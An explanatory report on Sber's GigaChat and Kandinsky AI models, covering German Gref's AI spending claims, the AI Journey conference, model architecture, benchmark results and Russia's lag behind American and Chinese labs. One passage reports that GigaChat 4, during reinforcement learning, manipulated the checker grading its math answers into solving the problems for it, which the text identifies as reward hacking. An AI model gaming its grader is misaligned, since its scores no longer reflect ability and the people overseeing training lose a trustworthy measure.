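# Sber's GigaChat and Kandinsky models, and German Gref's effort to keep Russia in the AI race

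## Why does a Russian state bank build AI models?

Sberbank, which has gone by the name Sber since 2020, is Russia's largest bank. By 2022 it held about a third of the country's bank assets. The Russian state owns 50% plus one share through the National Wealth Fund, and private shareholders own the rest. Sber also develops two families of generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or video on request. GigaChat consists of language models and an assistant of the same name, and Kandinsky models generate images and video.

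Building AI models is unusual for a bank, and Sber does it in large part because of German Gref, who has run the company since 2007. He was previously Russia's economy minister and is a close associate of President Vladimir Putin. In 2020 he dropped "bank" from the brand and announced that the company would become an "ecosystem" of mostly digital services, such as an online cinema, music, food delivery, cloud storage and taxis.

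Much of that expansion has lost money. Sber's non-core businesses brought in 419.3 billion roubles in the first nine months of 2026 and cost almost 536 billion, the Russian business daily Kommersant reported in *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026). Gref told investors in November 2026 that Sber would give up businesses with no prospect of profit in the medium term and keep subsidising only those it considers strategic. The same plan emphasises AI above all.

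### Four terms and a chronology

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce computer code. A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing the numerical values the model learned, so that others can run and modify it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. An accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend.

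Sber was building Russian-language models before ChatGPT existed. Its 2020 model, ruGPT-3, followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Sber later developed GigaChat from that line of models.

| Date | Language models | Kandinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ruGPT-3 | |
| November 2022 | | Kandinsky 2.0 |
| April 2023 | Closed test of GigaChat | Kandinsky 2.1 |
| July 2023 | ruGPT-3.5, with open weights | Kandinsky 2.2 |
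| September 2023 | GigaChat opens to the public | |
| November 2023 | | Kandinsky 3.0 |
| December 2024 | First open weights under the GigaChat name | Kandinsky 4.0, for video |
| March 2025 | GigaChat 2 | |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3, two models with open weights | Kandinsky 5.0 |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 | |
| September 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, which works through a problem before it answers | |
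| 26 November 2026 | GigaChat 4 | New Kandinsky models |

Sber has sped up its GigaChat releases. It took almost two years to get from the first closed test to GigaChat 2, but released GigaChat 3, 3.5 and 4 in a span of about twelve months. GigaChat had roughly 2.5 million users by February 2024. Quartr's *Sberbank of Russia (SBER) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, a digest for investors, lists more than 12 million monthly users of Sber's AI for 2025, which may include users of products other than GigaChat.

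### What AI earns and what it costs

On 12 November 2026, at Sber's annual Investor Day, Gref said that AI had earned the bank about 1.5 trillion roubles over the past three years (about $18 billion at the exchange rate of the time). But ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026) reports that he also said generative AI does not yet pay for itself, for Sber or any other company in the world that builds it. He added that Sber is saved by having started to use AI very long ago.

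The headline figure therefore covers the return on all of Sber's AI, and none of the totals shows what GigaChat itself brings in. A year earlier, Gref had told reporters that nearly all the money he was counting as AI investment would go into generative AI, but "we will get the payoff from artificial intelligence as a whole" (Interfax, *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026*, 2025). Most of that payoff presumably comes from the models that a large lender runs anyway to decide who gets a loan and on what terms.

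In December 2025, Gref forecast that AI would have a financial effect of 550 billion roubles in 2026 and listed the components, which are the best public indication of how Sber calculates AI's financial effect. Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025) reports that he named extra revenue from individualised offers, better pricing, lower credit exposure and lower costs. He also described an AI assistant that drafts loan offers, and said that 96% of the corporate clients who use Sber's loans had already received individualised offers.

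Every item on that list compares Sber with a hypothetical Sber without AI. An auditor can check how much interest a borrower paid, but nobody can check whether a borrower would have defaulted, or what Sber would have charged, without the model. The estimate depends on the baseline Sber's own analysts choose, and that choice matters a great deal when the result is this large. Quartr's digest puts the effect for 2025 at more than 450 billion roubles, in a year when the group's net profit was 1,706 billion. The trillions are better read as management's estimate than as earnings in the accounting sense, though it is easy to believe that AI helps a bank with 110 million active retail customers lend more profitably.

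The published figures are also inconsistent. In November 2025 Interfax reported Gref as saying that AI would generate 1.4 trillion roubles "in 2024 and 2025". With a little over 450 billion for 2025, that would leave more than 900 billion for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the 1.4 trillion was meant to cover 2024 to 2026, it matches annual figures of about 400 billion, 450 billion and 550 billion. It seems most likely that Gref misspoke or was misreported, and the later figure of 1.5 trillion over three years is the one to use.

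Gref put Sber's AI spending at just over 100 billion roubles in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, with 350 billion planned for 2026, or 600 billion in all (about $7 billion). The plan for 2026 equals about a fifth of Sber's net profit for the previous year. Gref said that only fairly large companies that have learned to make money from AI can afford to develop models. A large part of the reason a bank does so in Russia is that few other companies there make profits on Sber's scale.

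Set beside each other, these numbers also show the return thinning. In an earlier conversation with Putin, which Reuters' *Sberbank CEO tells Putin of huge returns on its AI investments* describes, Gref claimed about $3 billion a year from AI on an annual investment of about $1 billion. The figures for 2025 give the same ratio, three roubles of claimed effect for each rouble spent. For 2026 the forecast effect and the planned spending give about 1.6. (The ratio is crude, since the effect covers all AI and the spending covers almost only the generative kind.)

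Gref told investors that the balance between what AI earns and what it costs will worsen from 2027 to 2029, because spending will have to grow faster than the payoff. Lenta.ru's *Греф предсказал снижение выгоды от внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports his justification that Sber cannot carry out its strategy without the investment. He also shares the view, which he attributed to Google's president, that investing too little would cost far more. Around the same time, he said that Sber has no reverence for neural networks and would calmly give them up if it had to. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that Sber's strategy depends on the investment, and the budget suggests that Sber is acting on that claim.

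Shareholders do not know how large that budget will be. The previous three-year strategy included 600 billion roubles for AI, but the one for 2027–2029 gives no figure, as Коммерсантъ pointed out in its headline. Gref said Sber would invest in its own data centres and might buy companies in that market. The target for return on equity, the profit a bank makes on its shareholders' capital, fell from at least 22% to at least 21%.

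Sber hopes its spending on AI will give it a new business. Its stated goal for 2029 is to be one of the leading "architects and builders" of Russia's agent economy, according to a press release quoted in Рассейкина's *Сбер создал стратегию развития до 2029 года, поставив целью человекоцентричность* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. For customers, Gref described a personal assistant, which he compared to a navigator, that would help with everyday problems based on their interests and long-term aims, according to Lenta.ru's *Греф рассказал про ИИ-помощника россиян* (2026). If Russians come to run their shopping and finances through such an assistant, its owner will stand between buyers and sellers, a position that a bank has obvious reasons to want for itself and to fear someone else holding.

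### The argument from productivity

Gref also makes a broader economic case for AI. At a conference called "Made in Sber" on 4 December 2026, he said that the year had been hard, the economy was cooling, and the old model of growth had run its course because resources were short. The only way out, he said, was higher productivity, "to work not more, but smarter", and the main tool for that was AI (Мулько, 2026, *Греф рассказал, что может повысить производительность труда в России*).

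Sber's own planning is consistent with this premise. Its strategy assumes that Russian output will grow by only about 1.5% a year from 2027 to 2029, according to В городе N's *В день своего 185-летия Сбер представил новую Стратегию 2029* (2026). Gref makes the conventional argument that an economy short of resources can grow only by getting more out of the ones it has.

The step from there to AI is weaker. Productivity rises when firms use a technology and change how they work, and Gref had conceded a week earlier that this is going slowly. Asked about a bubble in AI, he agreed that there is one and said that the pace of adoption lags behind the cost of developing the technology. In *Греф заверил, что "пузырь" в сфере ИИ сдувается без угрозы для экономики*, Тюлюбаева (2026) also reports his view that such a lag is normal for any new technology and that the bubble is deflating gently. He may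 be right, but he is recommending a product he sells, and the only large Russian result he can offer so far is Sber's estimate of its own gains.

### AI Journey

Sber and the state bring their AI policies together once a year at AI Journey, a conference Sber holds in Moscow. The AI Alliance, through which large Russian companies coordinate their work on AI, backs the event. The conference seems to have started in 2016, if it has been held once a year. The 2022 edition was the seventh (Business Report, 2022), the 2025 edition the tenth (Capital Ethiopia, *AI Journey 2025 brings together AI scientists worldwide*, 2025), and the latest the eleventh (Ведомости, *Путин принимает участие в конференции AI Journey*, 2026).

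The conference runs for three days, one each for society, business and science. Sber says the 2025 event drew more than 300 speakers from over 20 countries, including India, China and the United States (Bacudo, 2026, *Sber plans three-day AI Journey conference in Moscow*). The Business Report article, which is sponsored content, claims that the 2022 event had 50 million views from more than 180 countries in two days and calls it the world's biggest scientific event in AI. The speaker count is more useful than online views, which are a poor measure of scientific standing. The 2026 programme was also to include a business forum for the BRICS+ countries, the group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

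Several competitions run alongside, including the AI Challenge for children and young people and the AIJ Contest for experienced specialists. The Russian State Library reports that the 2024 AIJ Contest attracted entrants from 20 countries, who submitted over 4,800 solutions to four tasks for a prize of 8.5 million roubles (about $100,000). The tasks dealt with generative AI, robotics and systems of cooperating agents. An award called "AI Leaders" is open to young researchers and to teams from Russian companies and regions.

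The 2026 AI Journey conference took place from 26 to 28 November. In early September Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, had announced it for 25–27 November, and *Александр Ведяхин* (Титоренко, 2026), an advertisement for Sber, still gives those dates. On 19 October the organisers postponed it by a day (Осипов, 2026, *Тренды ИИ-индустрии. Названы новые даты проведения AI Journey 2026*). Коммерсантъ's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026), published on the opening day, confirms the later dates and reports that Putin spoke at the plenary session. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also took part.

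Putin attends Sber's AI conference, AI Journey, every year. *Путин примет участие в конференции "Сбера" по ИИ* (Кашеварова, 2026) quotes his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who called the visit a tradition when he confirmed it. Putin probably announces AI policy at a bank's conference because the state controls the bank, its chief executive is an old associate of his, and it builds some of the country's best-known models. The officials who would have to carry out any instruction are also on the programme. Asia-Plus' *AI Journey 2025 Conference* listed an address by Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration. In 2026, Dmitry Chernyshenko of the Russian government helped open the business day, according to *Бизнес и БРИКА. Как пройдёт второй день конференции AI Journey* (Осипов, 2026).

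Sber gets something in return. It released GigaChat 4 and the new Kandinsky models on 26 November, the day Putin spoke.

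## How are GigaChat and Kandinsky built, and how well do they perform?

GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 41 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, of which eight work on a given token, plus one shared expert that works on every token (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*).

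### How a mixture of experts works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" gets different numbers from "bank" after "savings". A neural network then processes the result. In a conventional, "dense" model, this is one large network, and every token passes through all of it.

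GigaChat 4 has 256 smaller networks instead, the experts. A component called the router scores each expert for the token at hand and picks the eight with the highest scores. The token goes through those eight and through the shared expert, and the layer adds up the results:

output = shared expert + g₁ × expert₁ + … + g₈ × expert₈

Each weight g comes from the router's score for that expert. The next such layer repeats the selection with its own router and experts. The model then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. The division of labour among experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects, and it rarely matches what a person would call a speciality.

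The arithmetic needed to process a token depends on the number of active parameters, so GigaChat 4 needs roughly a seventeenth as much as a dense model of the same size. All 708 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts.

Sber also lowers memory use by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which normally reduces quality somewhat. In its model card for an earlier version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber reports that doing part of the training in 8 bits recovered the lost quality and sometimes gave better results than 16 bits.

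### From 20 billion parameters to 708 billion

The first open model under the GigaChat name was much smaller. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by developers at the Sber company SaluteDevices, describes a model with 64 experts per block and two shared ones. It reports that the design trained twice as fast as dense models such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and answered with 40% less delay.

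| | First open model | GigaChat 3 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | GigaChat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20 billion | 702 billion | 432 billion | 708 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.3 billion | 36 billion | 28 billion | 41 billion |
| Share active | 17% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Attention | Standard | Compressed | Compressed and linear | Sparse and linear |

The last row of the table concerns the memory and computation needed to process long texts. For every token it has read, a model with standard attention stores a set of numbers in what is known as the KV cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. It compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a document doubles the memory the cache needs and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

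GigaChat 3 used multi-head latent attention, a technique from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek that stores the cache in compressed form. GigaChat 3.5 replaced some of those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size table of numbers. With each token, the layer slightly fades the old contents, corrects the entry related to the new token, and writes in the new information. The table cannot hold every detail of a long text, so Sber kept some of the older layers.

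Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, reports that the saving is about three quarters of the cache per token. More than twice as much text fits into the same memory, and the model generates text about 20% faster. Sber also added a second component that predicts upcoming tokens for the main model to check, which can speed up generation by up to 2.2 times.

GigaChat 4 uses both linear attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, counts 48 layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and 16 of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Sber's press release, carried by Псковское агентство информации as *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), mentions only linear attention, while Antipov mentions only DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

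In a sparse layer, a small scoring component selects the earlier tokens most relevant to the new one, and the model compares the new token only with those. This saves computation but does not shrink the cache, because any part of it may be needed for a later token. Three quarters of GigaChat 4's layers have a memory of fixed size, while the other quarter have a growing memory but limited computation per token. With these two techniques, Sber raised the maximum input from 262,144 tokens to 1,048,576, or about 2,000 to 2,500 pages.

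### What "trained from scratch" means

Sber's developers describe their models as "trained from scratch, without relying on foreign base weights" on the project's GitHub page, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*. The parameters started as random numbers and took their values from training on Sber's own collection of text. Some other Russian developers instead took a foreign model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and trained it further on Russian text.

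The claim is credible. GigaChat 3.5 differs from DeepSeek's models in size and in its mix of layers, so Sber could not simply have copied the weights. Sber has also published versions of GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 from partway through training, which lets outsiders follow how the models learned.

Sber's developers say DeepSeek V3 inspired the design of GigaChat 3. The repository for the first open model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, carries the tag "deepseek" and contains a file called modelling_deepseek.py. RockTalk, an outside developer, converted a small GigaChat model for Apple computers and lists its architecture as DeepSeek V3 in *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B*. The GigaChat team also acknowledge in their paper that their use of many small experts alongside shared ones follows DeepSeek's work.

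Sber overstates its originality in calling GigaChat 3.5's hybrid attention "self-designed", since several of the dozens of open models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have the same ingredients. Tencent's Hy4 uses eight of 256 experts plus a shared one. A model built on Qwen3.8-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 layers of fuller attention, the same numbers as GigaChat 4. The techniques are public, and developers of open models normally borrow from each other in this way. Sber's achievement is getting the combination to train stably at 432 and then 708 billion parameters, which takes engineering skill.

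The training data also makes the model less than purely Russian. The first open model was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The largest part was web text, 64% of it English and 26% Russian, with most of the rest in Portuguese and Arabic. The team added books, academic papers and code. To reduce the computation needed to process Russian, they built a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after trying more than a hundred candidates. A tokenizer with longer pieces of Russian words in its vocabulary produces fewer tokens per page for the model to process.

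GigaChat's training has since come to rely far more on synthetic text, which other models generate. The first open model's training data included 9 billion tokens of it. GigaChat 3.1's included about 5.5 trillion, according to immers.cloud, a company that rents out computing power. Some of that text may have come from foreign models, even if GigaChat was trained "from scratch", because the term only means that its starting weights weren't taken from another model. For GigaChat 4, Sber raised the planned amount of training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

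### Training after the text

After this stage, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Sber next trains it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. For GigaChat 3.5, Sber added online reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Sber credits this step with the gains in following instructions.

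Reinforcement learning also produced the oddest item in the GigaChat 4 press release. During training, the model exploited the system that checked its answers to math problems, getting it to solve the problems instead. Sber lists this among the model's abilities, alongside porting a Mario game to the Mac, and says none of its earlier models had done it.

AI safety researchers call this reward hacking and treat it as a fault in training. A model that gets its score by manipulating the checker is learning to manipulate checkers, and the score no longer measures its ability in mathematics. Sber evidently caught this case, but didn't explain in the press release how it did so or what it changed afterwards.

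### MERA and the Russian language

MERA is a set of Russian-language tests that covers knowledge, reasoning, school examination questions and ethics. When GigaChat 2 came out in March 2025, Sber advertised its largest version, GigaChat 2 Max, as first on MERA. The GigaChat team's own paper gives it a score of 0.670, slightly behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the American company Anthropic (0.682), DeepSeek V3 (0.677) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.675). The gaps between these models are small, and Sber could fairly have described GigaChat 2 Max as level with the leaders. The human benchmark is 0.852.

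MERA is not independent of Sber. Alena Fenogenova, the MERA paper's first author, worked on evaluation for GigaChat and coordinated its research. Nikita Savushkin also worked on both MERA and GigaChat, and Denis Dimitrov co-wrote the MERA and Kandinsky 3 papers. Foreign models have still ranked above GigaChat on MERA, so there is no reason to suspect that the rankings are rigged.

A more realistic worry is that GigaChat was trained on tasks like those in the test. One MERA task, ruModAr, asks for arithmetic under altered rules. The first open GigaChat, with 3.3 billion active parameters, scored 0.853 on it, compared with 0.729 for GPT-4o and 0.573 for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Yet on MATH, a standard set of mathematical problems, the same GigaChat scored 0.462, compared with 0.704 for a small Qwen model. Since GigaChat did so well on an unusual task but was mediocre at ordinary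 mathematics, it was probably trained on exercises similar to ruModAr.

GigaChat has an advantage in Russian. On RuBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian, the first open GigaChat model scored 0.675 and the small Qwen scored 0.373. On Sber's composite measure of conversation in Russian, GigaChat 4 scored 86 points, Qwen 3.5 scored 82, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 73.

Scores from different years are inconsistent, though. Sber's card for GigaChat 3.5 lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 61.7% on MERA's text tasks, lower than the older DeepSeek V3 scored in the 2025 paper, which suggests that the test or the set-up changed in between. In the same card, GigaChat's score on those tasks fell from 71.2% for version 3.1 to 67.3% for version 3.5, while most of its other scores rose.

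### Coding and knowledge

GigaChat 4's largest gains are in programming. Sber ran all the tests in this table itself, and the figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.89 | 64.70 | | | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.26 | 30.30 | 61.80 | 71.67 | 77.78 |
| DeepSWE | 35.40 | | 74.34 | | |
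| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.91 | | 43.42 | | |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model edits the code, and the project's tests check whether the bug is fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests a model on tasks done through the command line. DeepSWE consists of longer software engineering tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions from many fields.

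Sber's card for the instant version of GigaChat 3.5, which answers without a separate stage of reasoning, gives a much lower SWE-bench score of 42.6% and a lower Terminal-Bench 2 score of 13.48%. The higher figures most likely belong to GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, although a better program for connecting the model to its tools could also have raised them.

The gap between modes on this test has nearly disappeared with GigaChat 4, which scores 80.82% with instant answers and 80.89% with reasoning, according to Faisal. If the set-ups are comparable, the instant score has nearly doubled since July. GigaChat 3.1 had solved 8.6%.

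Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the contrast between coding and knowledge. Developers can give a model an enormous number of coding exercises and score its answers automatically by running the code. But obscure facts in chemistry or classics have to be in the training text, and the model has to retain them. Humanity's Last Exam also requires long reasoning, so GigaChat 4's low score may reflect weakness there too.

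GigaChat 4 looks weaker at coding on DeepSWE, where it solved fewer than half as many tasks as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model it beat on Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Verified is an old, widely used test with public solutions, and developers have had years to train for problems like those in it. DeepSWE is closer to what Sber advertises, a model that works alone for hours on a large project, and judging by that test, GigaChat 4 is well behind the best open models.

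Sber's composite scores obscure this. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a promotional release, gives GigaChat 4 a programming score of 85. All three software results in the table are below 85, so the composite must include easier tests or leave some of these out. Sber's choice of rivals also makes its flagship look stronger. It compared the model with several strong open models, but Faisal points out that it left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which are among the very best.

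Sber's published comparison for GigaChat 3.5 was more modest and easier to check. Sber claimed that the model came close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures, according to IT Brief UK. The model card supports this, with GigaChat averaging 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0 over fifteen tests.

No independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November, two days after its release, according to Faisal. Anyone with enough hardware can now do so, since the weights are public. An outside engineer has already compressed the earlier GigaChat 3.5 for Nvidia chips. *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4*, which documents that work, describes the same mixed attention that Sber lists in its model card and reports that the model chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, as GigaChat 4 does.

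### Kandinsky

Kandinsky models are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate how to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. A second network turns the user's text into numbers that steer every step towards a matching picture. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, which saves a lot of computation.

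Video works the same way, except that the model cleans up all the frames of a clip together. If it made each frame separately, a character's face or coat would change from one moment to the next. Clips are short because all their frames have to match, and ten seconds at 24 frames a second is 240 images.

Kandinsky 6.5, which Sber presented along with GigaChat 4, extends this control. Sostav's *«Сбер» представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reports that the video model can combine several people, objects and places from separate photographs in one clip. Users can also set the first and last frames of a scene, and the model fills in the movement between them. Clips can now last up to 10 seconds, at up to 2K resolution. The image model reproduces faces from photographs more accurately and can write legible text, long a weak point of image generators. ITWeb also reports that Kandinsky can make simple infographics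 and that its videos have better sound, music and speech.

Sber also released Kandinsky SR 2.0, a set of models that enlarge images and video to up to 8K. Going from 2K to 8K multiplies the number of pixels by about sixteen, so most of the detail in the result is the model's prediction of what a sharper picture would contain.

Kandinsky 6.5 is harder to judge than GigaChat 4. Neither Sostav nor ITWeb reports a comparison with another company's models, and video has no pass-or-fail test like running a program. Evaluators usually show people two clips made from the same description and ask which is better.

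### Licences

Sber published GigaChat 4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model with almost no conditions. It had used the same licence for the first open GigaChat and for GigaChat 3. Sber offered its best GigaChat 2 models only as a service, so opening the flagships is a fairly recent policy. Because the training data remains closed, outsiders can run and modify GigaChat but cannot reproduce it.

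The smaller GigaChat 4 37B, with 37 billion parameters, has a stricter licence that allows individuals to use it for non-commercial purposes only. Sber may have given away the large model and restricted the small one because few companies have the hardware to run the flagship, while the small model runs on a single accelerator and businesses might pay for it.

Sber released Kandinsky 5.0 with open weights under the MIT licence and has made the SR 2.0 upscalers public, but it offers Kandinsky 6.5 through the GigaChat assistant.

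## How far behind is Russia by Gref's account, and how much do chips explain?

Sber's executives usually say that Russia is six to nine months behind the United States and China in AI. By its own scores, GigaChat 4 is about a year behind American labs in coding, perhaps half a year behind Chinese ones, and further behind both on academic questions. A shortage of accelerators explains much but not all of that gap.

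### What Gref and Vedyakhin have said

In 2023 Gref told the Federation Council, the upper house of Russia's parliament, that Sber depended above all on foreign hardware. The most critical item was probably graphics cards, the chips most AI developers use as accelerators. Marrow reports in *Russia's Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace* that Gref also told the lawmakers Sber had largely freed itself from imported software, and that he hoped Chinese production would solve the hardware problem in time.

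At a financial technology conference in November 2024, Gref put Russia 6 to 18 months behind OpenAI and Google and named the shortage of computing power as one of the main reasons. He said Sber used to consider a 40-megawatt data centre very large, but now wouldn't look at a site below 200 megawatts and preferred 300 to 400. www1.ru's *Названы причины отставания российских ИИ-решений от OpenAI и Google* adds that the head of the rival T-Bank, Stanislav Bliznyuk, had trouble finding room for even two 50-megawatt data centres and questioned the electricity tariffs. Both bankers were making their case to the people who allocate electricity and set its price.

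A few weeks later Vedyakhin told Reuters the gap was six to nine months "on a range of parameters", without listing them. In the interview, which Inside Telecom's *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions* carries in full, he told foreign readers that sanctions on computing power had not stopped Russia because its scientists and engineers were making up for the shortage. He also warned Russian regulators that bans could lose the country the race. Vedyakhin said Russia would not compete in building giant data centres, which seems at odds with Gref's search for 400 megawatts.

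Vedyakhin repeated the estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag in June 2025, this time in a sales pitch. *Russia's Sberbank plans to unveil LLM with reasoning capacity* (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, 2025) reports his argument that companies preferred GigaChat anyway for its Russian, its stable performance and its use of servers inside the country. He said about 15,000 companies were using it. The estimate had not changed in half a year, so it looks more like a stock answer than a new measurement.

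Bryanski reports that in May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, Gref told Russian state television he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. He was publicly asking his hosts for the chips while presenting them to Russian viewers as a benefit of the partnership with Beijing.

Gref made his most ambitious promise on 23 October 2026, at a conference of Sber's corporate university. He said Sber would make another leap in 2027 and show the whole world that a country under unprecedented sanctions can develop "the whole technology stack", a phrase that normally covers everything from chips to applications. *Греф анонсировал технологический прорыв Сбербанка в 2027 году* (Карпенко, 2026) describes new tools that combine several technologies, and mentions Sber's work on robotics. Gref set no target for judging the leap. According to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь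 технологический стек* (2026), he also admitted that Sber did not clearly understand what the agent economy is or its own place in it. Three weeks later, Sber presented investors with a strategy to become one of that economy's leading architects.

At AI Journey on 26 November, Gref said that AI progress had sped up two to three times in 2026 (РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026)). He told journalists that models had become 13 times cheaper that year, by Sber's own count, and that this guaranteed the technology would be affordable (РИА Новости's *ИИ-модели подешевели в 13 раз, заявил Греф* (2026)). He did not explain the calculation. Together, the two claims support a large AI budget because they imply that the country cannot wait and that the money will buy more each year.

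### Counting the months

One way to test these estimates is to find the first American and Chinese models that matched a score GigaChat 4 reached in November 2026.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | American model | Lag in months | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.89 | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9, November 2025 | 12 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 80.6, April 2026 | About 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.26 | GPT-5.4: 75.1, by April 2026 | At least 7 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, between April and August 2026 | 3 to 7 |
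| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.91 | Grok 4: about 25, July 2025 | 16 | Kimi K2 Thinking: 23.9, November 2025 | 12 |

The first row is the best supported. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) gives the American score, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* confirms that no model had passed 80% before. GigaChat 4 matched the American score almost exactly a year later. DeepSeek's reported score for V4-Pro is lower than GigaChat 4's by one or two tasks out of 500, which is too little to matter.

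In DeepSeek's April comparison, GPT-5.4 scored above GigaChat 4's level of 71% on Terminal-Bench, and V4-Pro scored below it, at 67.9%. By August, a newer build of V4-Pro had scored 87.9% on version 2.1 of the test, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The test versions differ, but DeepSeek most likely passed 71% between April and August.

A model's score on Humanity's Last Exam depends on whether it may use tools such as web search. The August build of V4-Pro scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. Sber reports 43.42% for the related V4.1 Flash, so Sber presumably tested without tools, and the table uses scores without tools.

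Vedyakhin's estimate of six to nine months is therefore fair for coding if the comparison is with China, but too short if it is with the United States. Gref's wider and less quoted range of six to eighteen months fits the American comparison better. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 and found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. A model seven months behind DeepSeek would then be about fifteen months behind the best American models.

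The dates of the first reasoning models also support this estimate. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Sber's Russian rival Yandex announced reasoning in its search engine in May 2025. When Vedyakhin repeated his estimate that June, he was still testing a beta version of Sber's reasoning model, so Sber was already nine months behind OpenAI. Sber says it added reasoning to GigaChat's web version in 2025, which puts it 9 to 15 months behind OpenAI and 5 to 11 months behind DeepSeek. GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning followed only in September 2026.

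These counts probably understate Sber's lag. Developers run their own tests with their own software and limits on effort, and a latecomer has had longer to train for them. In July 2026 GigaChat 3.5 solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a level Anthropic had passed 21 months earlier, in October 2024. If the counts are right, Sber closed nine months of the gap in four months. Some of that is real improvement, but GigaChat 4's weak DeepSWE result suggests that not all of it is.

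Comparing release dates also leaves out the stronger models that labs have not yet released. If Gref is right that AI advanced two to three times faster in 2026, a twelve-month lag now represents as much progress as a lag of two or three years did before. Russia could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability.

### The accelerators Sber has

Two sets of American rules keep Nvidia's best chips from Sber. Export controls, in force since February 2022, require a licence to ship advanced chips to Russia, even when a factory outside the United States made them with American technology. Blocking sanctions, which Washington imposed on Sber itself in April 2022, freeze the bank's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022.

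Sber already had two supercomputers with Nvidia chips by then. Christofari, named after the bank's first depositor, dates from 2019 and has about 1,200 V100 chips. Christofari Neo followed in 2021 with more than 700 of the faster A100 chips. On the standard speed test for supercomputers, Christofari reached 6.7 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second) and Neo reached 11.95.

Those machines are not enough to explain GigaChat 4. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a model at six operations per active parameter per token:

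6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one and a half times the figure for DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek trained in roughly two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. With the same number of these chips and the same efficiency, Sber would have needed about three months. Christofari Neo has fewer, slower chips and would have taken well over a year, so Sber must have a newer cluster, or access to someone else's, with roughly one or two thousand modern accelerators. Sber has not published a total. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s at one site in 2024.

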